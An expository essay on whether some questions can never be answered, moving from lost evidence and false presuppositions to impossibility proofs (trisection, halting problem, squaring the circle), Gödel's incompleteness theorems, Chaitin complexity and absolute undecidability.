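Destroying a record can make a fact impossible to recover. A ball released at the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and nobody can work out from its final position where on the rim it started. Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, takes this example from Elliott Sober and adds that how much information about the past has been lost is an empirical question.

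In 2005, the American philosopher Turner predicted that scientists would probably never know what colors the dinosaurs were, because what was known about fossilization gave some reason to think that the evidence was gone. Jakob Vinther, then a graduate student, suspected that melanosomes, the tiny pigment structures in feathers, might survive in fossils. In The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*, Vinther recalls that everyone thought the idea was a whim. But in 2008 he and his colleagues showed that melanosomes do survive, and two years later another team used their shapes to infer that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

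Turner considers several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One is to predict only that existing methods will not answer a question. That prediction would have been correct, since nobody has worked out a dinosaur's color with the methods available before 2008. But Turner finds the rule too cautious, because some predictions about future methods seem safe. Nobody will ever learn whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago, or exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid hit. Only a tiny share of tyrannosaurs became fossils, so the fossil record does not contain the number. By contrast, paleontologists had known of fossil feathers since 1861, but nobody before Vinther had thought to look for pigment structures in them.

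The same difference matters for burned writing. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into charcoal. Scholars opened part of one scroll in the 1980s and gave it a readability score of zero, according to *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered with help* (Kolirin, 2026). In June 2026 researchers announced that they had read what remains of it from end to end without unrolling it. They X-rayed the scroll, traced the rolled sheet through the scan, flattened it digitally and used machine learning to bring out the ink. They recovered about 22 columns of a Greek work on ethics.

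The Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to open the scroll had destroyed its outer layers, leaving a core about 8 centimeters tall out of an original 19 to 24. The researchers could therefore read only the lower part of each column. The scholars of the 1980s were wrong about the charred core because the ink was still there. It is much safer to call the text of the missing parts unrecoverable, though another copy of the book could still turn up.

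### Questions that assume something false

Sometimes a physical theory implies that there is no answer to find. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, nobody can know both the exact position and velocity of an electron at the same time. Some physicists think the electron has both but that we cannot know them together. The more common view is that it does not have both, so asking for both values assumes something false.

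The best-known example is the question of how fast the Earth moves through the aether. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light needs a medium to travel through, as sound needs air, and called this medium the aether. Since the Earth goes round the Sun at about 30 kilometers per second, they expected it to move through the aether too. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the speed of this motion by comparing beams of light sent along two perpendicular paths, but did not find the expected difference.

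The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained this by proposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction they are moving, by just enough to cancel the effect. In his mature theory, the Earth has a speed through the aether, but no experiment could ever reveal it, so the question could never be answered. In 1905 Albert Einstein explained the same results without an aether. Physicists came to prefer his theory, in which the question has no answer because there is no aether for the Earth to move through. The two theories predict the same measurements, so experiments of this kind alone could not show whether the question had an undiscoverable answer or no answer.

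"How fast does the Earth move through the aether?" falsely assumes that the aether exists, but nobody could have seen this from the wording, which has the same form as "How fast does the Earth move round the Sun?" A question with a false assumption looks like any other open question until somebody discovers the error. That discovery settles the question in Hilbert's sense.

### Why few research questions are like this

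Two of these cases refute the argument if it is meant to cover every question. The request for a truth that nobody ever knows has correct answers, but its wording is enough to show that nobody will ever know one. A defender can reply, as with the seven-sided polygon, that a proof has settled the question, but the proof starts from the wording alone. The burned tree counts against the demand for an answer or a mathematical proof, for the same reason the burned letter does.

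Neither case helps much with research. The logical proof works only on questions about what people will know, such as whether p is true and nobody ever knows it. A scientist wants to know whether p is true, and the proof does not apply to that question.

Lost evidence usually concerns single events, whereas scientists more often ask about kinds of things. Astronomers can learn what stars are made of from the ones they can see, even though nobody can analyze the light of a star that has always been beyond the horizon. Even in the study of the past, the questions most likely to stay unanswered forever are about details that scientists rarely investigate. Turner warns that this is partly because researchers lose interest in questions they have no way to answer. The number of tyrannosaurs, for example, would help scientists study the ratio of predators to prey, or how a species' numbers affect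 its risk of extinction, and it might seem more interesting if anyone had a way to count them.

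## How mathematics proves that a problem cannot be solved

Mathematicians can prove that no method of a given kind will ever solve a problem, including methods nobody has thought of yet. A physical law can also make evidence impossible to obtain, but physicists may later revise the law.

In most of these proofs, the mathematician fixes which steps are allowed, finds a property that everything reachable by those steps must have, and shows that the target lacks it. For example, a chess bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, because it moves only diagonally and a diagonal move never changes the color of its square.

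### Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees

Greek geometers wanted to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compasses. They could do this for some angles, such as a right angle, but they found no general method. An angle of 60 degrees cannot be trisected this way, and the proof needs little more than school algebra.

A proof that a problem cannot be solved starts from exact rules. Lützen (2011), in *Mathematical Impossibility in History and in the Classroom*, sets out the rules for ruler-and-compass constructions. One may draw only a straight line through two given points or a circle with a given center and radius. Any point where these lines and circles cross counts as a new given point.

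The construction starts with two points one unit apart. An angle of 60 degrees is easy to construct, because it is the corner of an equilateral triangle. Trisecting it would give an angle of 20 degrees. Measuring one unit along one arm of that angle and dropping a perpendicular to the other would then give a segment of length cos 20°. So to prove that the 60-degree angle cannot be trisected, it is enough to show that no construction produces this length.

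1. For every angle θ, cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. Take θ = 20° and write x for cos 20°. Since cos 60° = 1/2, this gives 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. With y = 2x, it becomes y³ − 3y − 1 = 0.
2. No fraction solves this equation. Suppose y = p/q in lowest terms. Then p³ = q²(3p + q), so q divides p³. Since p and q have no common factor, q must be 1 or −1, and y is a whole number. But y(y² − 3) = 1, so y divides 1 and can only be 1 or −1. Neither works.
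3. In coordinates, a line has an equation of the first degree and a circle one of the second. Finding where they cross therefore takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. A construction thus builds up a chain of number systems. The first contains just the fractions, and each later one adds the square root of some number d from the system before it. Every number in the new system has the form a + b√d, where a and b belong to the old one.
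4. Suppose a construction did produce cos 20°. Then some system in its chain contains a solution of y³ − 3y − 1 = 0. Take the first that does. By step 2 it is not the system of fractions, so the solution is a + b√d, where b is not 0 and √d is not in the older system.
5. Put a + b√d into the equation and multiply out. The result has the form P + Q√d = 0, with P and Q in the older system. If Q were not 0, √d would equal −P/Q and would belong to the older system. So Q is 0, and therefore P is 0 too. Using a − b√d instead gives P − Q√d, which is also 0, so a − b√d is a second solution.
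6. The three solutions of a cubic equation with no y² term add up to 0. The third solution is therefore −2a, which belongs to the older system. This contradicts step 4, where we took the first system that contains a solution. So no construction produces cos 20°.

This follows from a general theorem that only numbers whose degree is a power of two can be constructed with ruler and compasses. The degree of a number is the degree of the simplest equation, with fractions as coefficients, that it satisfies. For example, √2 has degree two because it solves x² = 2. The number cos 20° has degree three because it solves a cubic equation with no fractions among its solutions, and a cubic that could be broken down into simpler equations would have one. Doubling the cube is impossible for the same reason, since it requires the cube root of 2, which also has degree three. Wantzel published the theorem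 in 1837, while he was still an engineering student.

The theorem applies only to the permitted tools. If we make two marks on the ruler, we can trisect any acute angle by a method attributed to Archimedes. Draw a circle centered on the corner O of the angle, with a radius equal to the distance between the marks, and let A and B be the points where it crosses the arms. Extend AO beyond O and out of the circle. Slide the ruler, keeping it against B, until one mark lies on the circle at a point C and the other on the extended line at a point D. The angle at D is a third of the original angle. Call it α. CD and CO are equal, so the angle COD is also α, and the angle OCB is 2α. OB and OC are equal, so the angle OBC is 2α too. The original angle AOB is the sum of the angles at D and B in the triangle ODB, which is 3α.

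A construction must also end after a finite number of steps. Any angle can be halved with ruler and compasses, so one can construct a quarter of 60 degrees, then a sixteenth, then a sixty-fourth, and so on. The sum of these angles gets as close to 20 degrees as one likes. Five terms give about 19.98 degrees, which is accurate enough for most carpentry, but no finite number of terms gives exactly 20.

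Mathematicians have often got round an impossibility by changing the rules. Lützen's *A History of Mathematical Impossibility* (2023) gives the example of complex numbers, which mathematicians invented so that equations such as x² + 1 = 0 would have solutions. This limits how far Rescher's argument about unforeseeable concepts applies. Future geometers may well have tools that nobody can imagine today, but those tools will not change which lengths ruler and compasses can produce.

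### The halting problem and Hilbert's tenth problem

Some computer programs finish, and others run forever, like one that keeps adding 1 to a number. It would be useful to have a checker that could take any program and determine whether it will ever stop. Simply running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. Turing proved in 1936 that there can be no such checker. He worked with a closely related question about machines that print digits, but textbooks usually give the argument in this form:

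1. Suppose there is a checker H. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always finishes and correctly reports whether P would stop on that input.
2. The text of a program can itself serve as an input. So we can write a program D that takes any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop if given its own text. If H reports that P would stop, D enters an endless loop. If H reports that P would run forever, D stops at once.
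3. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D will stop, D runs forever. If H reports that D will run forever, D stops.
4. H is wrong about D either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

This is called a diagonal argument because it uses the diagonal of an imagined table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text. Each cell records whether the program in that row stops when given the text in that column. D does the opposite of each diagonal entry, so it differs from every row in at least one place and cannot be in the table. This is a contradiction, because the table lists every program.

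In this proof, the permitted means are all possible programs. Each program, used as a checker, gives a wrong answer or no answer in at least one case.

The theorem does not identify any program whose behavior people can never find out. If someone offers a checker that always finishes, we can write the matching D, run the checker on it and conclude that the opposite of its answer is true. So we can easily settle the case that the checker gets wrong. Many other cases are easy too, and some that look hopeless are eventually settled. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. In 1990 nobody knew whether this program would ever stop. We now know it never will, because Andrew Wiles has since proved Fermat's last theorem, which rules out such numbers.

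Poonen's example of an undecidable family, polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, comes from Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a procedure that would determine which of these equations have a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. The proof shows how to write down, for any program and input, an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. A procedure for equations would therefore give a halting checker, which Turing had shown cannot exist.

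Some equations are easily shown to have no whole-number solution. For example, 6x + 9y = 5 has none because 3 divides the left side but not the right. For equations with only one unknown, there is a general procedure, since any whole-number solution other than 0 must divide the last nonzero coefficient, much as in step 2 of the trisection proof. If an equation has a solution, a systematic search will eventually find it. If it has none, the search will never establish that, and no single procedure can detect all such equations.

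The trisection theorem is stronger in one way, because it shows that a specific angle, 60 degrees, cannot be trisected with the permitted tools. Neither Turing nor Matiyasevich proved anything like this about a single program or equation.

### Squaring the circle

A circle of radius 1 has area π, so squaring it means constructing a segment of length √π. Anyone who could do that could also construct π, and π would then solve some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Lindemann proved in 1882 that π solves no such equation. He extended a method that Charles Hermite had used for e, the base of natural logarithms, and showed that if a nonzero number a solves such an equation, then eᵃ solves none. But e^(iπ) = −1, where i is the square root of −1, and −1 solves x + 1 = 0. So iπ does not solve any such equation, and therefore π does not either.

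By then the Academy of Sciences in Paris had refused for more than a century to examine attempts to square the circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, reconstructed the decision from the Academy's manuscripts. On 3 May 1775 the members were considering a paper by La Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who gave π as 256/81 by defining a square root as an eighth of a number. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on the subject since 1686. According to the minutes, examining them took a lot of time and achieved nothing, so the members voted to stop.

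The Academy later published four reasons. The first was that James Gregory and Isaac Newton had proved the impossibility of the "indefinite" quadrature, which means finding the area of any sector of a circle from its chord. The other three concerned the people who sent in papers. Seventy years of experience had shown that they could not be talked out of their errors, many believed a rumor that governments had promised a large reward, and some had ruined their families. A doctor in Lyon, for instance, staked a large sum on his solution and had to pay after an academician found the mistake. Jacob thinks the Academy exaggerated this danger, since barely ten of about 150 authors behaved unreasonably.

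The mathematical reason was weaker than it looks, because a general method can be impossible even when particular cases are easy. For example, a right angle can be trisected with straightedge and compass, although no such method trisects every angle. So even a sound proof about sectors in general would leave open whether the whole circle could be squared. Mathematicians also disagreed about what Gregory and others had proved. Lützen (2014), in *17th century arguments for the impossibility of the indefinite and the definite*, blames the disputes partly on imprecise statements of the results.

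The Academy had better evidence than it used, because in 1768 Johann Heinrich Lambert had proved that π is not a fraction. Jacob says this attracted little attention at the time. The proof refuted La Frainaye and everyone else who claimed that π was exactly equal to some fraction. Before Lambert, academicians had to refute proposed fractions one at a time. In 1751, François Nicole rejected a value of about 3.14159293 by calculating that a polygon with 24,576 sides, drawn around the circle, gave a smaller number. Lambert's proof was not enough to show that the circle cannot be squared, because √2 is not a fraction either and is easy to construct.

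Academicians had long believed that the circle could not be squared, though no one had proved it. Jacob quotes a remark from the Academy's memoirs for 1701 that geometers would long ago have agreed on this if they dared to decide on the strongest likelihood alone, without absolute proof. Even earlier, around 340 AD, Pappus classed trisecting an angle and doubling the cube as problems that could not be solved with ruler and compasses, and made fun of a colleague who kept trying, as Lützen notes in his 2011 paper.

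The members' belief alone does not explain the decision of 1775, since they could have made it in 1701. Jacob attributes the delay largely to one academician, Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, who for over ten years dealt with nearly all these papers and tried to teach their authors some mathematics. In 1775 he took over editing an astronomical almanac and had less time for the papers. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, who had thought such reports useless since about 1750, then got his way.

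Jacob nevertheless thinks the underlying reason for the ban was that nearly all scholars were certain the problem had no solution. That certainty probably explains why no scholar objected to the ban, but it does not explain the timing. The Academy also did not need that certainty to justify leaving the next paper unread. Its members only had to know that the paper was very unlikely to be correct, and 300 failures by people who mostly misunderstood the question were good evidence of that. The ban would therefore have been sensible even if a geometer had been about to find a construction.

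The Academy did not treat the question as settled either. In 1777, two years after the ban, it examined a paper titled "On the impossibility of squaring the circle". Jacob suggests that the members may have hoped for a real proof, but the paper contained speculations about atoms instead.

The decision was therefore a policy for saving time, although the people who adopted it also held a correct and fairly well-founded belief. When experts stop reading attempts at a problem, it is easy to confuse such a policy with such a belief. They may have stopped more because of the quality of the attempts than because they know whether the problem can be solved.

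### What made the proofs possible

Hilbert did not define "procedure" when he posed his tenth problem in 1900. The lack of a definition would hardly have mattered if somebody had found a procedure, because mathematicians could have checked that it worked. But a negative answer is a claim about every possible procedure, so nobody could state it exactly, let alone prove it, until Turing and others defined the term in the 1930s. Impossibility proofs often come late partly because they require more exact terms than solutions do.

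A proof of impossibility also needs a complete account of what the permitted tools can do. In 1754 the French historian of mathematics Jean-Étienne Montucla claimed to prove that ruler and compasses cannot trisect every angle. He argued that trisection leads to an equation with three solutions, whereas lines and circles cross in at most two points. His conclusion was right, but he overlooked that a construction can use many circles in succession. The same reasoning would wrongly rule out Gauss's 17-sided polygon, which leads to an equation with eight solutions. Wantzel's proof succeeds because it covers constructions with any number of steps.

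Even Wantzel's proof had a gap, because he needed to show either that a certain equation has no repeated solutions or that repeated solutions would not affect the proof, and he did neither (Lützen, 2009, *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*). The Danish mathematician Julius Petersen supplied the missing argument in the 1870s, but apparently nobody pointed out the gap until Robin Hartshorne did around 2000. The theorem survived because mathematicians agree on what a complete proof must contain, so they could identify the missing step and check that Petersen had supplied it.

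Mathematicians took longer to agree that impossibility was something to prove. Pappus offered no proof of his claim and gave no sign that he thought one was needed. Lützen argues that mathematicians of Wantzel's time still saw their work mainly as constructing solutions, and regarded a proof that no solution exists as a comment on mathematics rather than a result within it. In Lützen's view, this was the main reason they ignored Wantzel's paper for so long. The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel helped to change this attitude. Mathematicians had long looked for a formula that would solve every equation of the fifth degree using only arithmetic and roots. Abel proposed asking first whether such a formula exists, so that "no" would be as valid an answer as "yes", and in 1824 he proved that it does not.

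Lützen's 2011 paper distinguishes impossibility results by what is missing: an object such as a number, a construction or algorithm, a proof within a theory, or a proof about a theory. He finds that mathematicians came to accept these kinds of result as provable in roughly that order. They were especially slow to accept that one can prove that no proof exists. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami described a surface which shows that Euclid's parallel postulate cannot be derived from Euclid's other axioms, but even Beltrami took some time to realize he had shown this.

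## Why a formal system cannot pick out its own unanswerable questions

Beltrami reached his result by reasoning about Euclid's axioms from outside, which took ingenuity, rather than by deriving it from them. Mathematicians' work would be easier if they could find, inside one formal system, either an answer to each question or a proof that the system contains no answer. The incompleteness theorems that Gödel published in 1931 rule this out for every consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic.

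### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel coded the proofs of a formal system, which are strings of symbols, as numbers, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. A system F that includes arithmetic can therefore express sentences such as "F proves X". Gödel used this to construct a sentence G that is equivalent, provably in F, to "F does not prove G". The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* set out the rest of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

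1. Suppose F proves G. Checking the proof is a finite calculation, and F can reproduce it. So F proves "F proves G".
2. Because of the equivalence, F also proves "F does not prove G".
3. Steps 1 and 2 make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
4. G is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove it, so G is true.

Gödel needed slightly more than consistency to show that F does not refute G either. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough. Every consistent system of this kind therefore has an independent sentence, and this is the first incompleteness theorem.

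The second theorem comes from carrying out steps 1 to 3 inside F. The steps are elementary enough to carry out in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, or in any stronger system. So F proves "if F is consistent, then F does not prove G", which amounts to "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system does not do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

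The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against concluding that some truths are absolutely unprovable, because any system that takes such a truth as an axiom proves it.

### Proving that something is unprovable

The second theorem has a consequence for every sentence X, whatever it is about:

1. An inconsistent system proves every sentence. So if there is even one sentence that F does not prove, F is consistent.
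2. F can reproduce this short argument. So for any X, it proves "if F does not prove X, then F is consistent".
3. Suppose F proves "F does not prove X". Together with step 2, this gives a proof in F that F is consistent.
4. By the second theorem, only an inconsistent system contains such a proof. So a consistent F never proves "F does not prove X", for any X at all.

A proof of independence would have to include a proof of this kind, so a consistent F cannot prove that any sentence is independent of F.

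Boolos (1994), in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, uses the claim that two plus two is five as an example. We can prove that this claim is false. But if mathematics is consistent and a single formal system captures all of it, that system cannot prove that it contains no proof of the claim. The limit applies to plain falsehoods as much as to deep open problems, so we learn nothing about a sentence from F's failure to prove it unprovable.

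Despite this limit, F can often prove the conditional statement "if F is consistent, then X is independent of F". ZFC, the usual system of set theory, proves this about the continuum hypothesis. Anyone who is confident that ZFC is consistent can therefore conclude that ZFC leaves the hypothesis open, even without a proof in ZFC of its consistency.

But that belief can be wrong. Raatikainen, in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, recalls that the American philosopher W. V. Quine ended a 1940 book by proving Gödel's theorem for his own new system. Rosser then showed that the system was inconsistent. The sentence supposed to be true and unprovable was therefore false and provable, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence. Raatikainen concludes that we have exactly as much reason to believe a system's Gödel sentence as to believe that the system is consistent.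 The evidence for consistency is overwhelming for elementary arithmetic, but for some of the strongest set theories it consists mainly of the fact that nobody has yet found a contradiction.

### Listing the independent sentences

One might hope to avoid the question of proof altogether and simply write a program that prints all the sentences independent of F and no others. This is impossible too:

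1. A program can list every sentence that F proves, by generating all strings of symbols and checking which of them are proofs. It can list every sentence that F refutes in the same way.
2. Suppose another program lists exactly the sentences that are independent of F.
3. Run these programs side by side and wait for a given sentence X to appear. F proves X, refutes it, or does neither, so X must turn up on one of the lists. If F is consistent, it turns up on only one.
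4. This would be an algorithm for determining whether F proves any given sentence.
5. There is no such algorithm. If a program stops, F proves that it stops, by working through the run. Assume that F never proves this about a program that runs forever. Then the algorithm in step 4 would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So the program in step 2 cannot exist.

A longer argument gives the same result for any consistent F, without the assumption in step 5.

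A program can list infinitely many independent sentences, because if G is independent, so are "G and 1 = 1", "G and 2 = 2", and so on. But a program that prints only independent sentences must also miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, one could add those by hand to complete the list.

A stronger system can identify some of the sentences that a weaker one leaves open. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes Gödel's view of how this happens. Second-order arithmetic, which deals with both whole numbers and sets of them, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It can therefore prove that the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic is true but unprovable in Peano arithmetic. Second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but third-order arithmetic can prove it, and the pattern continues up through the systems of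 set theory. In each case the mathematician recognizes the unanswerable question by using axioms that the system under study lacks.

But no single stronger system that proves only truths can identify every sentence independent of Peano arithmetic. A program can list all the sentences that the system proves to be independent, and every sentence on that list is independent. No program can list all the independent sentences and nothing else, so the list must omit some.

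Wantzel's theorem made it possible to sort all regular polygons by factoring, but no theorem will ever provide a mechanical way to sort all sentences of arithmetic into answerable and unanswerable. This is the most exact version of the claim that no internal mark separates answerable questions from the others, though it does not rule out marks that work for particular kinds of sentence.

### Goldbach's conjecture and the Collatz conjecture

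The form of some open problems means that any proof of their independence would also answer them. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested, in effect, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 28 = 5 + 23. At the start of 2025 nobody had proved or refuted this conjecture. The argument that follows depends only on the conjecture's form, so it would still hold if the conjecture were settled.

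If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and anyone could confirm this by trying all the smaller primes. Peano arithmetic can reproduce any finite calculation, so in that case it could refute the conjecture. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic cannot refute the conjecture, the conjecture is true.

So a proof that Peano arithmetic cannot refute Goldbach's conjecture would be a proof of the conjecture. Anyone who showed that the conjecture is independent of Peano arithmetic would have to show that Peano arithmetic cannot refute it, and would therefore have proved the conjecture. A proof only that Peano arithmetic cannot *prove* the conjecture would be less informative, because this would also be true if the conjecture were false.

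The same holds even when no formal system is specified. If nobody could ever settle Goldbach's conjecture, even with unlimited time to calculate, it would have to be true, since a long enough search would find any counterexample. So nobody can know that it is unanswerable in this sense, because anyone who knew that would also know the answer. Raleigh's argument about whether any empirical question is insoluble has a similar structure, but this one applies to a question that mathematicians care about.

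The Collatz conjecture looks just as simple. Starting from any positive whole number, you halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and it too was unsettled at the start of 2025.

A starting number could fail to reach 1 in two ways. It might enter a loop that does not include 1, which a finite calculation would show. Or the numbers might grow without limit, which no finite calculation can show, because the sequence might still come down after any number of steps. If the conjecture fails only in the second way, Peano arithmetic might be unable to refute it even though it is false.

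A proof that Peano arithmetic cannot refute the Collatz conjecture would therefore show that there are no other loops, but not that every number reaches 1. Someone could in principle prove the full conjecture independent and still not know whether it is true. Whether a proof of independence would also answer a question thus depends on the question's logical form, which people can read off the wording in advance, although they cannot tell from the form whether the question is answerable.

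### Almost all long strings

In the 1970s the computer scientist Gregory Chaitin found a large set of questions that nearly all have the same answer, though a given formal system cannot prove that answer for any of them. The complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string that repeats 000101 a million times is six million bits long, but a very short program can print it. A string without any such pattern needs a program about as long as itself.

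Counting programs shows that most strings have no pattern. There are 2^(1,000,000) strings of a million bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(999,989) programs shorter than 999,990 bits, which is less than 2^(999,990). Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^10, or 1,024, of the strings can have a complexity below 999,990 bits, and more than 99.9 percent have at least that complexity.

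In *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, Chaitin (1974) proved that for every formal system F there is a limit such that F cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. To see why, suppose that a proof checker for F, with its axioms and a search routine, takes 80,000 bits to write.

1. Set the program to go through all the proofs in F until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity of more than 100,000 bits. It then prints that string and stops.
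2. Suppose F contains such a proof. The program finds one and prints a string s.
3. A program of 80,000 bits has now printed s, so the complexity of s is at most 80,000.
4. F proves that the complexity of s is more than 100,000. But F also proves that the shorter program prints s, by working through the run. So F is inconsistent.
5. If F is consistent, then, it never proves of any string that its complexity is more than 100,000 bits.

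Eighty thousand bits is 10,000 characters of ordinary computer code. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimates that the limit for Python programs is well under that, even for ZFC. Its example is a film of the whole observable universe during its first billion years, showing every atom. Surely no program of 10,000 characters could produce this film, but ZFC cannot prove that.

For each million-bit string, we can ask whether its complexity is at least 999,990 bits. The answer is yes for more than 99.9 percent of the strings, but F cannot prove this for any of them. If F proves only truths, it cannot disprove it for those strings either, so more than 99.9 percent of these questions are independent of F. Yet F cannot prove that any particular one is independent. Someone who tosses a fair coin a million times can be more than 99.9 percent sure that the resulting string belongs to this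 majority. She is relying on a general rate, like someone who bets on a lost breakfast, but her rate has been mathematically proved.

These statements have the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. If such a statement is false for some string, a short program prints that string, and one can find the program by running all the short programs.

A stronger system can do better. Chaitin showed that one extra axiom, stating how many programs of at most n bits eventually stop, is enough to identify every string of complexity at most n. With this number, one can run all those programs side by side until that many have stopped, then look at what they printed. Any string they did not print has a complexity greater than n. But for strings of a million bits, the axiom would be about a million bits long, and the calculation would take far longer than anyone could wait. Nobody would have any reason to believe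 the number either, since no algorithm computes it for every n.

The set of complex strings is also harder to list than the set of independent sentences. A program can list independent sentences forever by continuing the series that starts with "G and 1 = 1". But Chaitin proved that a program that lists only strings at least as complex as they are long can list only finitely many.

Chaitin argued that a system's limit reflects how much information its axioms contain, and that this explains incompleteness in general. Raatikainen rejects both claims. The argument above sets a ceiling on the limit based on the length of the axioms, but the actual limit may be much lower. A system with long, complicated axioms can be very weak, and one with simple axioms can be strong. A system can also leave a very simple sentence undecided. So people cannot infer from Chaitin's theorem that a complicated-looking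 question is independent or that a simple-looking one has an answer.

### Questions that no justified axioms would settle

So far "unanswerable" has meant unanswerable in a particular system. In *On the question of absolute undecidability*, Koellner (2010) calls a statement absolutely undecidable if no set of justified axioms decides it. The axioms must be justified because otherwise anyone could settle a question by adopting their preferred answer as an axiom.

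Gödel did not prove that such statements exist, but in a lecture in 1951 he connected them to a question about the mind. Here is his argument in outline:

1. Let K be everything that people could ever prove in mathematics if they had unlimited time and made no mistakes. Everything in K is true.
2. Suppose some formal system F* proves exactly what is in K.
3. Then F* proves only truths, so it is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, it does not prove that it is.
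4. It does not prove that it is inconsistent either, because that is false.
5. So K contains neither statement, and people could never prove or disprove that F* is consistent.

Gödel concluded that either no machine can match what the human mind can prove, or there are absolutely undecidable problems about whole numbers, or both. He believed the first and denied the second. According to Raatikainen, he thought that human reason would be fatally irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. But he admitted that his theorems did not prove this.

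He did call the either-or conclusion a "mathematically established fact". Koellner proves it rigorously from explicit axioms about truth and provability. Under one of these axioms, the idealized mind knows every truth of elementary logic, even those too long for any human to read. *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020) objects that no claim about the human mind can be a fact of mathematics alone. This seems right, since step 1 assumes that there is a definite set of everything people could prove, and nobody has shown that there is.

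If Gödel's argument is sound and F* exists, then the statement that F* is consistent is absolutely undecidable. But people could not prove that F* is correct, because that would also prove it consistent, so they could never establish by mathematics alone which statement this is. Gödel allowed that they might be certain of it on empirical grounds, and Raatikainen reports a similar suggestion by the philosopher John Burgess. Someone studying the brain might one day find strong evidence that human mathematical reasoning follows a particular set of rules. She would then have good reason to think that a specific sentence is true but beyond all human proof.

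### Martin-Löf's argument that there are no such questions

Martin-Löf (2013), in *Verificationism Then and Now*, took up the question that Schlick had asked in 1935, whether there are any unanswerable questions. Martin-Löf works in constructive mathematics, in which a proposition is true only if one can construct a proof of it. The argument needs just one substantial premise, known as the third law:

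1. If nobody can know that a proposition is true, then somebody can know that it is false (the third law).
2. Suppose some proposition is absolutely undecidable, so that nobody can know it to be true and nobody can know it to be false.
3. Since nobody can know it to be true, the third law implies that somebody can know it to be false.
4. This contradicts step 2. So no proposition is absolutely undecidable.

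The third law sounds implausible if one thinks of a lost letter or an uncounted tree. Its justification depends on the meaning of disproof in constructive mathematics, where to disprove A is to give a method that would turn any proof of A into a proof of a contradiction. If A cannot be proved, Martin-Löf argues, one can simply introduce such a method, because there will never be a proof of A to apply it to.

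Peluce quotes Feferman's translation of the result for mathematicians who do not accept the constructive meaning of truth. For them, it means only that nobody can produce a proposition A and show that A has neither a constructive proof nor a constructive disproof. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because anyone who shows constructively that A has no possible proof has disproved A.

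Peluce thinks it unfair to dismiss a new idea by translating it back into the terms it was meant to replace. Peluce objects to the third law because it goes from a general fact about what logical rules can reach to a specific piece of mathematical knowledge, that A is false. Poincaré held that real progress in a branch of mathematics requires insight into that branch. If he was right, no general method can turn facts about logic into knowledge of geometry or arithmetic.

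Peluce also considers reading "cannot be known" as a statement about the abilities of a person or idealized thinker. On this reading, the third law has little support. If a student cannot prove a theorem, it doesn't follow that the theorem is false. Even a thinker with unlimited resources might not be fully aware of what it can know.

Whether Martin-Löf or Feferman is right makes little difference to whether anyone can recognize a permanently open problem. If Martin-Löf is right, there are no absolutely undecidable propositions to recognize. If Feferman is right, there may be some, but no constructive proof will identify one.

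Koellner remarks that it is much easier to show that a particular statement is *not* absolutely undecidable than to show that it is, or that no statement is absolutely undecidable. The first requires only one justified axiom and a proof. The other two require a claim about every axiom anyone could ever justify. Hilbert's tenth problem raised the same difficulty until Turing and others defined what a procedure is, but nobody has a comparable definition of a justified axiom.

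### The continuum hypothesis

The best-known candidate for absolute undecidability is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies between the size of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Van Atten and Kennedy write in *Gödel's Modernism* that the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem conjectured in 1922 that the axioms of set theory then in use would not settle the hypothesis. Three years later Hilbert tried to prove the hypothesis. In 1929 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski wrote that he strongly suspected it was independent of the axioms but had no argument to offer.

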